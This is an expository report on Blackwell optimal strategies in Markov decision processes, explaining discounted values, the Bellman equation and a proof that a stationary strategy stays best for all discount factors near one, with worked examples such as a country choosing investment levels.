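# Blackwell optimal strategies: why one strategy stays best for every discount factor near one

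## What is a discounted decision process?

A Blackwell optimal strategy is a rule for making repeated choices that stays best for every degree of patience above a certain point. It is named after David Blackwell, an American statistician and mathematician, who proved in 1962 that such a rule exists whenever there are finitely many situations and finitely many choices in each. The theorem is about Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of repeated choices in which earlier actions help determine later circumstances. According to Feinberg and Shwartz's *Introduction* to a handbook on the subject, the model grew out of work on inventories, statistical testing and games in the 1940s and 1950s, and engineers now use it for stock control and telecommunications.

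### States, actions and strategies

A Markov decision process, or decision process for short, has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions for each state, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability p(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′. In each period the decision maker sees the state, picks an action, earns the reward and moves to the next state. This repeats forever.

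Solan's chapter *Markov Decision Problems* gives the example of a country whose technological level is High, Medium or Low. The country earns 10, 6 or 2 billion dollars a year at these respective levels, and each year the government invests 2 billion (heavy), 1 billion (moderate) or half a billion (light). The rewards below are income minus investment, in billions, followed by the probabilities of next year's levels.

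| Level now | Heavy | Moderate | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8; stays High | 9; High 1/2, Medium 1/2 | 9.5; High 1/4, Medium 3/4 |
| Medium | 4; High 3/5, Medium 2/5 | 5; stays Medium | 5.5; Medium 2/5, Low 3/5 |
| Low | 0; Medium 3/5, Low 2/5 | 1; Medium 2/5, Low 3/5 | 1.5; stays Low |

Light investment always earns the most this year, but heavy investment always gives the best odds for next year. Most of the theory is about this trade-off between immediate reward and future prospects.

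A history is the full list of states and actions so far, ending with the current state. A strategy assigns an action to every possible history, or a lottery over actions if the decision maker randomises. For example, one strategy is to invest heavily until the country has been High for three years running, then invest lightly for one. A stationary strategy depends only on the current state, so a list with one action per state describes it completely.

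The word "Markov" applies to the rewards and transition probabilities, which depend on the past only through the present state and action. The decision maker's choices may depend on the whole history. Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, point out that under a history-dependent strategy the sequence of states need not be a Markov chain. They add that nobody could carry out most such strategies over a long horizon, because the storage they need grows exponentially with its length.

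You can count the stationary strategies by multiplying together the number of actions in each state. The country has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 of them, and a process with ten states and ten actions in each has ten billion. There are infinitely many history-dependent strategies, even for the country.

Many authors write "policy" instead of "strategy". Feinberg and Shwartz warn that there is no general agreement on whether a "stationary" strategy can randomise; in this report it cannot, unless the text says otherwise. Solan uses "discount factor" for the quantity written here as 1 − β, so his patient decision makers have a factor near zero.

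### What a strategy is worth

The discount factor β is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. A reward of one unit that arrives n periods from now counts as βⁿ today. The discounted value of a strategy σ from starting state s is the expected sum

v(s) = E[ r₁ + βr₂ + β²r₃ + … ],

where r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards that σ brings in from s. If no reward is larger than M in size, the sum cannot exceed M(1 + β + β² + …) = M/(1 − β), so it is always finite.

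For a stationary strategy there is an exact formula. Fixing one action per state fixes one reward per state, which gives a vector r, and one row of transition probabilities per state, which gives a square matrix P. The entry of Pᵗ in row s and column s′ is the probability of being in s′ after t periods, having started in s, so the vector Pᵗr lists the expected reward t periods from now for each starting state. The vector of discounted values is therefore

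v = r + βPr + β²P²r + … = (I + βP + β²P² + …) r,

with I the identity matrix. The bracket is a geometric series, and it sums just as the series of ordinary numbers does. Multiply the first n + 1 terms by I − βP and everything cancels except I − βⁿ⁺¹Pⁿ⁺¹. The entries of Pⁿ⁺¹ are probabilities and βⁿ⁺¹ shrinks to zero, so the product tends to I. The infinite series is thus the inverse of I − βP, and

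v = (I − βP)⁻¹ r.

Equivalently, v = r + βPv, which means the value now is this period's reward plus β times the expected value of the next state.

Suppose the country always invests heavily and β = 0.9. Starting from High, it earns 8 a year forever, which is worth 8/(1 − 0.9) = 80. Starting from Medium, the value v satisfies v = 4 + 0.9(0.6 × 80 + 0.4v), so v = 73.75. A similar calculation for Low gives about 62.2.

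### Why one stationary strategy is best for a fixed β

Is always investing heavily the best the country can do at β = 0.9? The test is the Bellman equation, named after Richard Bellman, who worked out the method of dynamic programming in the 1950s. It asks for a vector v with

v(s) = maximum over actions a of [ r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

in every state s, where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Put in the three values just found. In Medium, heavy investment gives 73.75, moderate investment 5 + 0.9 × 73.75, or about 71.4, and light investment about 65.7. Heavy investment also comes out ahead in High (80 against 78.2 and 77.3) and in Low (62.2 against 61.2 and 57.5). The values solve the equation.

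We need a proof that this is optimal, even compared with strategies that depend on the past in complicated ways. The proof in Neyman's *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games* begins by treating the right-hand side of the Bellman equation as a function T. It takes any guess w at the values, one number per state, and returns a new vector Tw, whose entry for s is the maximum above with w in place of v. A solution of the equation is a vector that T leaves unchanged.

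Suppose two guesses, w and u, differ by at most d in every state. For any one action, the two brackets contain the same reward, and their averages over next states differ by at most d, so the brackets differ by at most βd. If each of several numbers changes by at most βd, so does the largest of them, so Tw and Tu differ by at most βd in every state. This makes T a contraction. Applying T repeatedly to any starting guess produces vectors whose successive differences shrink at least as fast as the powers of β, so the vectors converge to a limit v* that T leaves unchanged. There is only one such vector, because two of them at distance d would have to satisfy d ≤ βd, which forces d = 0.

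We can define a stationary strategy σ by choosing, in each state, any action that attains the maximum in the Bellman equation at v*. If σ has transition matrix P and reward vector r, the equation becomes v* = r + βPv*. By the formula above, v* is the discounted value of σ.

No strategy τ earns more than σ, even if τ uses memory or lotteries. Whatever has happened before period t, τ prescribes one of the actions over which the Bellman equation maximises, or a mixture of them. So, given the history up to the state sₜ in period t, the expected value of rₜ + βv*(sₜ₊₁) is at most v*(sₜ). The expected reward in period t is therefore at most E[v*(sₜ)] − βE[v*(sₜ₊₁)]. When we multiply these bounds by βᵗ⁻¹ and add them over the periods, each negative term cancels the positive term of the next period. After any finite number of periods, this leaves v*(s₁) minus one discounted term, which tends to zero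 as the number of periods grows. So τ earns at most v*(s₁), which σ earns. The choice of σ did not depend on the starting state, so the same σ is best from every state.

Solan gives a more intuitive reason why memory doesn't help. Suppose a strategy continues differently after two histories that end in the same state. The same future possibilities are available after both, so one continuation is at least as good as the other and can be used in both cases. Doing this for all histories produces a rule that depends only on the current state. The argument requires that, given the current state and action, rewards and probabilities don't depend on earlier history.

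Solan credits the theorem to a 1965 paper by Blackwell, but Blackwell (1962) wrote in *Discrete Dynamic Programming* that Ronald Howard had already solved the discounted problem in a 1960 book.

The theorem applies to one β at a time. A different stationary strategy may be optimal for another β (at β = 0 the country should always invest lightly), and nothing so far shows that a single strategy stays optimal for all β close enough to 1.

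### Two readings of the discount factor

In economics, β is the value today of one dollar received next period. Someone who is indifferent between one dollar today and 1.25 dollars next period has β = 1/1.25 = 0.8. If money earns interest at rate ρ per period, then β = 1/(1 + ρ), so ρ = (1 − β)/β, which falls to zero as β rises to one.

The discount factor β can also be read as the probability that the process continues for another period, with a decision maker who does not mind waiting. Mahajan (2024), in *Infinite horizon MDPs*, describes a machine that makes one dollar a day and breaks down for good at the end of any day with probability p. Its expected earnings are 1 − p dollars tomorrow and (1 − p)² the day after, so the expected total is a discounted sum with β = 1 − p. More generally, if each period of a decision process is the last with probability 1 − β, regardless of the state and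 the action, then period t takes place with probability βᵗ⁻¹, and the expected undiscounted total over the random lifetime equals the discounted value over an infinite one. The expected number of periods is 1 + β + β² + … = 1/(1 − β), so a factor of 0.9 corresponds to ten periods on average, 0.99 to a hundred and 0.999 to a thousand.

The two readings give every strategy the same value, so they lead to the same choices, and an observer who saw only those choices could not tell which reading applied. Shwartz's *Death and Discounting* examines how far this equivalence extends. It shows that an objective that adds up several discounted sums, each with its own factor, generally describes a process with partial information, not one with several time scales as might be expected. For example, the process may have one of two probabilities of ending, and the decision maker cannot see which.

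### Normalised value and gain

Discounted values grow without limit as β approaches one, because more of the future counts. The heavily investing country earns 8 a year from High, which is worth 80 at β = 0.9 and 800 at β = 0.99. Multiplying by 1 − β removes this effect. The normalised value, (1 − β)v(s), is a weighted average of the rewards, with weights (1 − β), (1 − β)β, (1 − β)β² and so on, which add up to one. It therefore lies between the smallest and the largest reward, and for any given β it ranks strategies just as the discounted value does. At β = 0.9 the country's normalised values from High, Medium and Low are 8, 7.38 and 6.22. At β = 0.99 they are 8, 7.93 and 7.80.

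These numbers are heading for 8, which is the strategy's gain, its long-run average reward per period:

g(s) = limit, as T grows, of (1/T) E[ r₁ + … + r_T ].

A country that always invests heavily eventually reaches High and stays there, so its gain is 8 from every starting state. Under other strategies, the gain can depend on the starting state. If the country invests heavily in High, moderately in Medium and lightly in Low, it never leaves its starting level, and its gain is 8 from High, 5 from Medium and 1.5 from Low.

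The limit of the average reward always exists under a stationary strategy, but it may not exist under a strategy that uses memory. In Neyman's example, a process moves between two states by the toss of a fair coin, and the decision maker can choose to earn 1 or 0 in any period. The decision maker alternates between blocks of ones and blocks of zeros, each so much longer than everything before it that the running average keeps swinging between nearly 1 and nearly 0. The toss that fixes the state in period two also decides which blocks are the ones. The expected reward is therefore exactly 1/2 in every period from the second on, and the average of the expected rewards converges to 1/2, even though the average reward does not converge in any run. Authors commonly avoid this problem by using the lower limit of the averages, which always exists, but they must still say whether they take the expectation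 before or after the limit.

### Why β = 1 is hard

Without discounting, the total reward is usually infinite. Always investing heavily and always investing lightly both earn the country an infinite total, although the first brings in 8 a year in the long run and the second 1.5. The total can also be undefined. If rewards alternate between 1 and −1, the running total alternates between 1 and 0 and has no limit.

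The proof also fails at β = 1, because T no longer brings guesses closer together. Adding the same constant to every entry of w just adds that constant to every entry of Tw. In a process with a single state and a reward of 1, T sends w to w + 1 and leaves no number unchanged, while with a reward of 0 it leaves every number unchanged. The matrix formula fails too, because each row of P sums to one, so I − P sends the vector of ones to zero and has no inverse. Convergence slows as β approaches 1. Repeated use of T is guaranteed to cut the error in a guess to a hundredth of its size within 44 rounds at β = 0.9, but at β = 0.999 the same guarantee requires 4,603 rounds.

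Howard had studied both the discounted and undiscounted cases. Blackwell called the undiscounted case "substantially more difficult" and approached it by keeping β below one, where all of the above holds, and letting β increase toward one.

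## What makes a strategy Blackwell optimal?

Suppose you must make a permanent choice between two streams of payments. Option A pays 10 today and 1 every day after that. Option B pays nothing today and 2 every day after that. As a decision process, this is a starting state with two actions, each leading to its own state, which repeats its daily payment forever.

The payments from tomorrow on have weights β, β², β³ and so on, which add up to β/(1 − β). So A is worth 10 + β/(1 − β) and B is worth 2β/(1 − β). B is worth more exactly when β/(1 − β) exceeds 10, which means β exceeds 10/11, or about 0.909.

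| β | 0.5 | 0.9 | 10/11 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A | 11 | 19 | 20 | 29 | 109 |
| Value of B | 2 | 18 | 20 | 38 | 198 |

Choosing B gives up 10 today for one extra unit a day, a return of 10 per cent a day, so B is better whenever the daily interest rate is below that. If β is instead the probability that the payments continue, B is better for anyone who expects them to last more than eleven days, counting today.

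Above 10/11 the answer never changes again, however patient the decision maker is. This makes B Blackwell optimal. In general, a strategy σ is Blackwell optimal if there is a number β₀ < 1 such that

v(s; σ, β) ≥ v(s; τ, β) for every β between β₀ and 1, every starting state s and every strategy τ,

where v(s; σ, β) is the discounted value of σ from s when the discount factor is β. In the example β₀ can be 10/11 or any larger number below one, but nothing smaller. Some authors require the inequality at β₀ itself as well, which makes no difference, because one can always raise β₀ a little.

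### One strategy for every β near one

The previous section showed that for every β there is a strategy that is best for that β. Blackwell optimality requires a single strategy that is best for every β above some cut-off. This is a much stronger requirement, because you must choose the strategy and the cut-off before you know β. The theorem in *Blackwell Optimality*, a chapter of lecture notes from Brown University, likewise fixes one cut-off and one stationary strategy before letting β vary.

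*Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation* (Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille, 2002) gives an example that satisfies the first statement but not the second. A process starts in a bad condition and can become good, after which it stays good. Each day the decision maker either works or collects. Working earns nothing but turns a bad condition good with probability 1/2. Collecting earns 1 if the condition is good and nothing otherwise. The decision maker never sees the condition or the earnings.

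After N days of work the condition is good with probability 1 − 2⁻ᴺ, so working for N days and then collecting forever has the normalised value βᴺ(1 − 2⁻ᴺ). One more day of work halves the chance that the condition is still bad, but it also delays every later reward by a day. The best N is 3 at β = 0.9, 6 at β = 0.99 and 9 at β = 0.999, and it grows without limit as β approaches one, so for any fixed N, N + 1 is better once β is close enough to one. More complicated schedules don't help, because if a schedule has a day of collecting followed by a day of work, swapping the two days improves it for every β close enough to one.

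The difficulty arises because the decision maker cannot see the condition. If they could, working until it turned good and then collecting would be best for every β.

There may also be no Blackwell optimal strategy because two strategies keep overtaking each other. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) gives an example in a robust decision process, where the decision maker knows only that the transition probabilities lie in some set and judges each strategy by its worst case. The values of two actions cross infinitely often as the discount factor β rises to one, so neither stays best. Strategies that use memory don't help, because the first action is the only best strategy at some discount factors arbitrarily close to one. Any Blackwell optimal strategy would therefore have to coincide with that action, but it is not best for all β near one.

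Neither problem can arise in a finite decision process with visible states and known probabilities, as the next section proves.

### Every starting state and every rival

Always investing heavily is a Blackwell optimal strategy for the country in the previous section. Solving the Bellman equation for general β shows that the strategy is best from High and Medium when β is at least 5/12, but from Low only when β is at least 5/8. A country at Low earns nothing while it invests heavily, whereas moderate investment earns 1 a year and still leads upward, though more slowly. At β = 0.6, heavy investment is best for a country that starts at High but not for one that starts at Low. The cut-off that works for all three levels is 5/8. With infinitely many states, each state could have its own cut-off below one without any single cut-off below one working for all of them.

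Some game theory texts use the term "uniformly optimal" for a property that depends on the starting state. Solan, in *Markov Decision Problems*, calls a strategy uniformly optimal at a given starting state if it is discount optimal from that state for every β close enough to one, and he adds that the literature also calls such strategies Blackwell optimal. For example, the strategy that keeps the country at its starting level (heavy investment in High, moderate in Medium, light in Low) is uniformly optimal at High. From Medium, the country could do better by climbing to High, so the strategy is not Blackwell optimal as defined above. Solan then proves that some stationary strategy is uniformly optimal at every starting state, and this report calls such a strategy Blackwell optimal.

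Definitions also differ in which strategies a Blackwell optimal strategy is compared with. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) compares stationary strategies only with each other. *Thresholds for Sensitive Optimality and Blackwell Optimality in Stochastic Games* (Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, 2025) also allows comparison with strategies that use the whole history. The choice does not matter in a finite model. For each β, some stationary strategy does as well as any strategy, so if no stationary strategy beats σ, no history-dependent strategy does either. Hordijk and Yushkevich proved a similar result in 1999 for decision processes with infinitely many states, under extra conditions.

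### Several strategies may qualify

The opening example could also include an option C that pays nothing today and, on every later day, pays either 4 or nothing with equal probability. C has the same expected payments as B, so both are Blackwell optimal.

Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that all stationary Blackwell optimal strategies have the same discounted value from every state at every β, including small β. Their values agree on an interval of β near one, where they are all optimal. The discounted value of a stationary strategy is a ratio of two polynomials in β, and two such ratios that agree on an interval agree everywhere. So no stationary Blackwell optimal strategy is best over a wider range of discount factors than another. They also have the same expected reward in every period, though one may be riskier than another. This is because the discounted value is a power series in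 β whose coefficients are the expected rewards in each period, and two power series that agree for all β have the same coefficients.

### What the definition leaves open

A Blackwell optimal strategy may do badly at small β. Someone with β = 0.5 who chooses B gets a value of 2 instead of 11. Its advantage over other strategies also need not grow steadily as β rises. In an example by Grand-Clément and Petrik, one option gives a reward of 1 today and nothing afterwards, and another gives a reward of 6 tomorrow and a loss of 8 the day after. The second is worth 6β − 8β², which exceeds 1 only when β is between 1/4 and 1/2. A very impatient person prefers the first option because tomorrow hardly counts, and a very patient person prefers it because the loss of 8 outweighs the gain of 6. Grand-Clément and Petrik also show how to build a process in which the better of two strategies changes at each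 discount factor in any chosen list.

Their example has a third option, which pays 8/3 tomorrow and costs 16/9 the day after. Its value is 1 at β = 3/4 and lower at every other β. At 3/4 it is as good as taking the 1 today, so it is discount optimal. Being best at one fairly high β does not make it Blackwell optimal, though, because it is worse than taking the 1 today at every higher β.

*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) describes how, in a finite process, the discount factors between 0 and 1 divide into a finite number of segments, each with a stationary strategy that is best throughout it. The strategy for the last segment, which reaches up to 1, is Blackwell optimal.

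Where the last segment begins depends on the process. Grand-Clément and Petrik give the example of choosing between getting nothing and paying 1 now for an income of ε in every later period. Paying is better when β is above 1/(1 + ε), which is about 0.990 for ε = 0.01 and about 0.9999 for ε = 0.0001. No single cut-off below one works for all decision processes, even among those with two states and two actions. A later section covers how to bound the cut-off for a particular process.

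The definition also doesn't specify how patient anyone should be. A person with β = 0.9 who chooses B over A loses 1 by their own valuation, and has no reason to choose B just because more patient people would. The concept does reduce the need to know β. As Solan notes, a decision maker who knows only that β lies within a range where one strategy is best can follow that strategy and lose nothing. He mentions countries negotiating a peace treaty, which are often patient, and investors who trade many times a day, for whom one period may last a minute.

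*Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019), which concerns programs that learn from rewards by trial and error, argues that among the strategies that are optimal for different discount factors, "some are more optimal than others". On this view, a researcher who uses a smaller β wants the Blackwell optimal behaviour, and the smaller β is a poor way to specify it. That may well be true if the researcher chose β only to make computing easier, but it doesn't follow for a person or a firm whose discount factor measures a real interest rate or a real risk that the process will end.

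### In what sense are they far-sighted?

Gaubert and colleagues describe Blackwell optimal strategies as the "most farsighted (or least greedy)" ones, because distant rewards gain weight as β approaches one. In the normalised value, the first ten periods carry 65 per cent of the weight at β = 0.9, about 10 per cent at 0.99 and 1 per cent at 0.999. The weight of any fixed number of early periods tends to zero. Early rewards still determine which strategy is better when later rewards are equal. If B's daily reward were only 1, like A's, A would be better at every β.

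The phrase "least greedy" can mislead, since the patient choice is sometimes to take the money now. The lecture notes in *Blackwell Optimality* include a server with two kinds of customer, one of which pays more per job. The server can't interrupt a job once it has begun. It can serve only the higher-paying customers and otherwise stay idle, so that it is free when the next one arrives, or it can also serve lower-paying customers whenever no higher-paying one is waiting. At every interest rate, one of these two rules is best. If the server has enough capacity for everyone, the second rule is Blackwell optimal, because at a low interest rate a short delay to a higher-paying customer costs almost nothing, while the fee from a customer who is never served is lost for good.

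Far-sightedness here also differs from planning for a distant deadline. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* offers the intuition that, if one looks sufficiently far ahead, no other strategy has a higher expected cumulative reward. This is right if looking further ahead means raising β, but it can fail if it means adding up rewards until a distant last day. In an example of Solan's, staying put pays 5 a day, while leaving pays 10 once and then 2 a day forever. Staying forever is best for every β above 5/8, so it is Blackwell optimal. But if the process ends after exactly T days, then for every T the best plan is to stay until the last day and then leave, which earns 5 more in total than staying throughout. With discounting there is no fixed last day on which to leave. If β is the probability of continuing, the expected time remaining is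 the same every day.

The loss of 5 averages only 5/T a day over T days. Rosenberg and colleagues use a looser criterion that tolerates such losses. They call a strategy Blackwell ε-optimal if its normalised value is within ε of the best for every β close enough to one, and its average reward is within ε of the best over every long enough fixed number of days. Staying forever meets this criterion for every positive ε. The problem with the hidden condition has no Blackwell optimal strategy, but it does have a Blackwell ε-optimal one for every positive ε, which is to work until the chance of a bad condition is below ε and then collect forever.

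## Why must such a strategy exist in a finite model?

Howard had already studied the undiscounted problem when Blackwell's 1962 paper approached it by letting β rise to one. Blackwell thought this method "rather simpler" than Howard's, and said his results went slightly beyond Howard's but were "still not complete".

Howard's method starts with any strategy, works out its values, switches to actions that look better given those values, and repeats. Below β = 1 each round raises the values, so no strategy can come up twice. At β = 1 the totals are usually infinite, so the method has to use relative values, which measure how much better it is to start in one state than in another. The equations for relative values leave some additive constants undetermined. Schweitzer and Federgruen's *Foolproof convergence in multichain policy iteration* gives an example in which a bad choice of these constants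 can make the method cycle.

Sladký (1974), in *On the Set of Optimal Controls for Markov Chains with Rewards*, describes the two notions of a good strategy that Blackwell introduced. Blackwell's "optimal" strategies are what later authors call Blackwell optimal. He called a strategy "nearly optimal" if the difference between the best discounted value at β and its own tends to 0 as β tends to 1.

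Suppose you can collect a single dollar either today or tomorrow. With discount factor β, collecting it tomorrow is worth β instead of 1. The shortfall, 1 − β, tends to 0 as β approaches 1, so waiting until tomorrow is nearly optimal. It isn't Blackwell optimal, because collecting today is better at every β below 1. Never collecting the dollar isn't even nearly optimal, because the shortfall is 1 at every β. The definition of nearly optimal uses the discounted value without normalising it. Normalising multiplies the value by 1 − β, which would hide this loss because 1 − β times any fixed amount tends to 0.

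Every Blackwell optimal strategy is nearly optimal, because its shortfall is 0 once β is close enough to 1. Proving that Blackwell optimal strategies exist therefore also proves that nearly optimal ones exist.

### Values are ratios of polynomials

Neyman, Solan's *Markov Decision Problems* and Grand-Clément and Petrik all give versions of the same proof. It starts from the formula v = (I − βP)⁻¹r for the values of a stationary strategy. Written as (I − βP)v = r, this is a system of n linear equations in n unknowns, where n is the number of states. Cramer's rule solves such a system with determinants:

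v(s) = det(Aₛ) / det(A),

where A is I − βP and Aₛ is the same matrix with the column for state s replaced by r.

A determinant is a sum of products, each with one entry from every row and column. Each entry of A is a constant or has the form a + bβ, so det(A) is a polynomial in β of degree at most n. One column of Aₛ contains only rewards, which don't involve β, so det(Aₛ) has degree at most n − 1. The value from each starting state is therefore a ratio of two polynomials in β.

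For the country that always invests heavily, det(A) is (1 − β)(1 − 0.4β)². After cancelling a common factor, the value from Medium is

(4 + 0.8β) / ((1 − β)(1 − 0.4β)),

which gives 73.75 at β = 0.9, as before.

### Two strategies can trade places only finitely often

Take two stationary strategies, σ and τ, and one starting state. Write their values from that state as N/D and N′/D′, using Cramer's rule for each. The difference is

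N/D − N′/D′ = (ND′ − N′D) / (DD′).

The denominator is positive for 0 ≤ β < 1. At β = 0 the matrix I − βP is I, so D and D′ both equal 1. For β < 1 the matrix is invertible, so neither D nor D′ can be zero, and a polynomial can't become negative without passing through zero. The difference therefore has the same sign as the numerator, ND′ − N′D.

The numerator is a polynomial of degree at most (n − 1) + n = 2n − 1. Either it is zero for every β, in which case σ and τ are always worth the same from this state, or it has at most 2n − 1 roots. One root is β = 1, because I − P has no inverse and so D and D′ are both zero there. That leaves at most 2n − 2 values of β below one where σ and τ can swap order. The country has three states, so each pair of strategies can swap at most four times from each starting level.

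The numerator keeps the same sign from its last root below 1 up to 1. So σ is either better than τ for every β close enough to 1, worse for every such β, or equal to it for every β.

### One strategy stays on top

Choose a sequence of discount factors that tends to 1, such as 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, .... For each of them, some stationary strategy is best from every starting state, by the theorem for a fixed β. The sequence contains infinitely many discount factors and there are only finitely many stationary strategies, so some strategy σ is best for infinitely many of the discount factors.

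For any other stationary strategy τ and any starting state s, there are discount factors arbitrarily close to one at which σ does at least as well as τ from s. The ranking of σ and τ from s stops changing at some point below one, so σ must do at least as well as τ from that point on. Because there are only finitely many choices of τ and s, the largest of these points, β₀, is also below one. For every β between β₀ and 1, σ does at least as well as every other stationary strategy from every starting state.

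The lecture notes in *Blackwell Optimality* reach the same conclusion by contradiction. If σ were not Blackwell optimal, there would be a second sequence of discount factors tending to 1 along which σ was not best. Because the model is finite, a single rival τ would have a strictly higher value than σ from a single state s at infinitely many terms of that sequence. At other discount factors arbitrarily close to 1, σ's value from s would be at least as high as τ's. The difference between the two values is continuous in β, so it would have infinitely many zeros. But the difference is a ratio of polynomials in β that isn't zero everywhere, so it can have only finitely many.

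Grand-Clément and Petrik get a slightly stronger result by taking the largest crossing point over all pairs of stationary strategies and all states. No ranking changes above that point, so any strategy that is discount optimal at even one β above it is Blackwell optimal.

### Rivals that use memory

The proof so far compares σ only with deterministic stationary strategies. The value of a randomised stationary strategy is also a ratio of polynomials, but there are infinitely many such strategies, so there might be no largest crossing point. If a strategy uses memory, its value need not be a ratio of polynomials.

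Suppose there is one state and you can collect a reward of 0, 1/2 or 1 each day. One strategy alternates between blocks of days collecting 1 and blocks collecting 0, with each block much longer than all the earlier ones together. As β tends to 1, the days that carry most of the weight move through block after block, so the strategy's normalised value keeps swinging between nearly 1 and nearly 0. It crosses 1/2 infinitely often, so neither this strategy nor the strategy of always collecting 1/2 stays better for all β close enough to 1.

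The theorem only requires that one stationary strategy stay best as β approaches 1. As the previous section noted, if no stationary strategy beats σ at a given β, no strategy with memory or lotteries does either. So σ is best among all strategies for every β between β₀ and 1, with the same β₀ as before. In the example, always taking 1 never does worse than either of the other two strategies.

This completes the proof that a Blackwell optimal strategy exists, and that it can be stationary and deterministic.

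### Finitely many intervals

The same argument describes the best strategy for every β, including those far from one. Leaving out pairs that are always equal, there are only finitely many points below one where two stationary strategies swap places from some starting state. No ranking changes between two neighbouring points, so a strategy that is best at one β in the gap is best throughout it. The range from 0 up to 1 therefore splits into the finitely many segments described in the previous section.

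The proof gives a loose upper bound on how often the best strategy changes. The country has 27 stationary strategies, which make 351 pairs. Each pair can swap at most four times at each of the three starting levels, so the list could contain up to 4,212 points. Solving the Bellman equation for each β shows that the best strategy actually changes five times.

| Discount factor | High | Medium | Low |
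|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5/26 (0.192) | Light | Light | Light |
| 5/26 to 5/19 (0.263) | Light | Moderate | Light |
| 5/19 to 20/59 (0.339) | Light | Moderate | Moderate |
| 20/59 to 5/12 (0.417) | Light | Heavy | Moderate |
| 5/12 to 5/8 (0.625) | Heavy | Heavy | Moderate |
| 5/8 to 1 | Heavy | Heavy | Heavy |

Most swaps on the longer list are between two strategies that are both worse than a third, so they make no difference to the decision maker.

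At each dividing point, the strategies that are best just below and just above it are both best, because their values are continuous in β. Other strategies can also be best at that point alone. For example, at β = 5/12, moderate investment in High is as good as light or heavy investment, but it isn't best in High at any other β.

The best value from a given state is a single ratio of polynomials on each interval of discount factors, and these pieces join without jumps. Solan mentions that Lehrer and co-authors determined in 2016 exactly which functions of the discount factor can arise this way.

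### A strategy that comes back

In the table, the country invests more in some state each time β rises past a dividing point, and it never returns to an earlier strategy. In other processes, a strategy can become optimal again at a higher β, as in the earlier choice between 1 today and 6 tomorrow followed by a loss of 8. An exercise in Solan's chapter is to find a process where this happens.

For example, suppose you start at home, where you can stay for a reward of 0 or set off on a three-day loop. The loop gives rewards of 3 on the first day, −10 on the second and 8 on the third, then brings you back home, where you choose again. There are three states, and you only have a choice at home, so there are two stationary strategies, always stay and always loop.

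One trip round the loop is worth 3 − 10β + 8β² at the time you set off. Trips start every three days, so the value of always looping is

(3 − 10β + 8β²) / (1 − β³).

The denominator is positive, and the numerator factorises:

8β² − 10β + 3 = (2β − 1)(4β − 3).

Both factors are negative when β is below 1/2, they have opposite signs between 1/2 and 3/4, and both are positive above 3/4. So looping is better than staying when β is below 1/2 or above 3/4, and worse when β is between them.

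| β | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth of one trip | 1 | 0 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| Value of always looping | 1.02 | 0 | −0.15 | 0 | 1.77 | 31.7 |

A very impatient person loops to get the 3 because later rewards and costs barely count. At β = 0.6, the cost of 10 counts as 6 and the 8 that follows it as only 2.88, so the two rewards add up to less than the cost. A very patient person counts all three days almost in full and gains about 1 per trip.

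Looping from home is Blackwell optimal, and β₀ can be 3/4. Looping is also best below 1/2, but the definition doesn't depend on that. Mixing the two strategies, such as staying for a week and then looping, doesn't help at any β, because each trip is worth the same whenever it begins. It is best to leave at once if that worth is positive and never to leave if it is negative.

In a process with n states, two strategies can swap rank at most 2n − 2 times at discount factors below one, so k swaps require at least k/2 + 1 states. The loop has three states, which allows up to four swaps, and it has two.

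### How a shortfall behaves near one

On the last interval, the best value and the value of any other stationary strategy are both ratios of polynomials in β, so the shortfall is one too. Such a ratio can't oscillate as β approaches 1, so the shortfall tends to 0, tends to a positive number or grows without limit.

The earlier examples cover all three cases. Collecting a dollar a day late has a shortfall of 1 − β, which tends to 0 as β approaches 1. Never collecting it has a shortfall of 1. Taking 10 today and 1 a day afterwards, instead of 2 a day from tomorrow, has a shortfall of β/(1 − β) − 10, which is 89 at β = 0.99 and keeps growing. Only the first strategy is nearly optimal in Blackwell's sense. A stationary strategy's shortfall is a ratio of polynomials in β. If it tends to 0 as β approaches 1, the numerator contains a factor of 1 − β that the denominator doesn't cancel, so the shortfall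 shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − β.

### Where the proof uses finiteness

With n states, the determinants are polynomials of degree at most n, so two values can cross only finitely often. Having finitely many states also means there are finitely many cut-offs, so there is a largest one.

The number of actions matters because, together with the number of states, it makes the list of stationary strategies finite. Without a finite list, there need not be one strategy that is best for infinitely many terms of the sequence. The problem with the hidden condition amounts to a single choice among infinitely many options, one for each number N of days to work before collecting. Working N + 1 days overtakes working N days at

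β = (2ᴺ⁺¹ − 2) / (2ᴺ⁺¹ − 1),

and stays ahead from there on. But these crossing points are 2/3, 6/7, 14/15, 30/31 and so on, and they have no largest member below one.

The proof also relies on the theorem that, at each fixed β, some stationary strategy is best. That theorem needs more than finite lists of states and actions. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* examines a decision maker who dislikes risk and judges the total discounted reward S by (1/γ) ln E[e^(γS)], where γ is negative, instead of by its expected value. Discounting multiplies the stakes of a gamble n periods away by βⁿ, and this decision maker is almost indifferent to risk when the stakes are small. The decision maker can therefore become bolder over time, so the best action in a given state can change even though the rewards and probabilities don't. The best strategy at a fixed β may then depend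 on the date, and there are infinitely many such strategies, so the proof fails at the step that chooses one strategy from a finite list.

Finally, the proof requires the values to be ratios of polynomials, or at least functions that can't cross infinitely often. The robust example from *Beyond discounted returns* fails only this condition, since it has finitely many actions and a stationary strategy is best at each β.

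### Why the proof doesn't find the strategy

Sladký calls Blackwell's existence proof nonconstructive, and the version above has the same weakness. It chooses σ as a strategy that is best for infinitely many discount factors in a sequence, but nobody can solve infinitely many problems to find it. Solving finitely many may mislead. In the loop example, staying at home is best at β = 0.55, 0.6, 0.65 and 0.7, but not at 0.8. The theorem guarantees that the best strategy eventually stops changing as β approaches one, but not that it has stopped by the largest β tried. However many answers agree, they don't prove that the strategy stays best unless you know how close to one the last change can be. A later section explains how to bound this from the data of the process.

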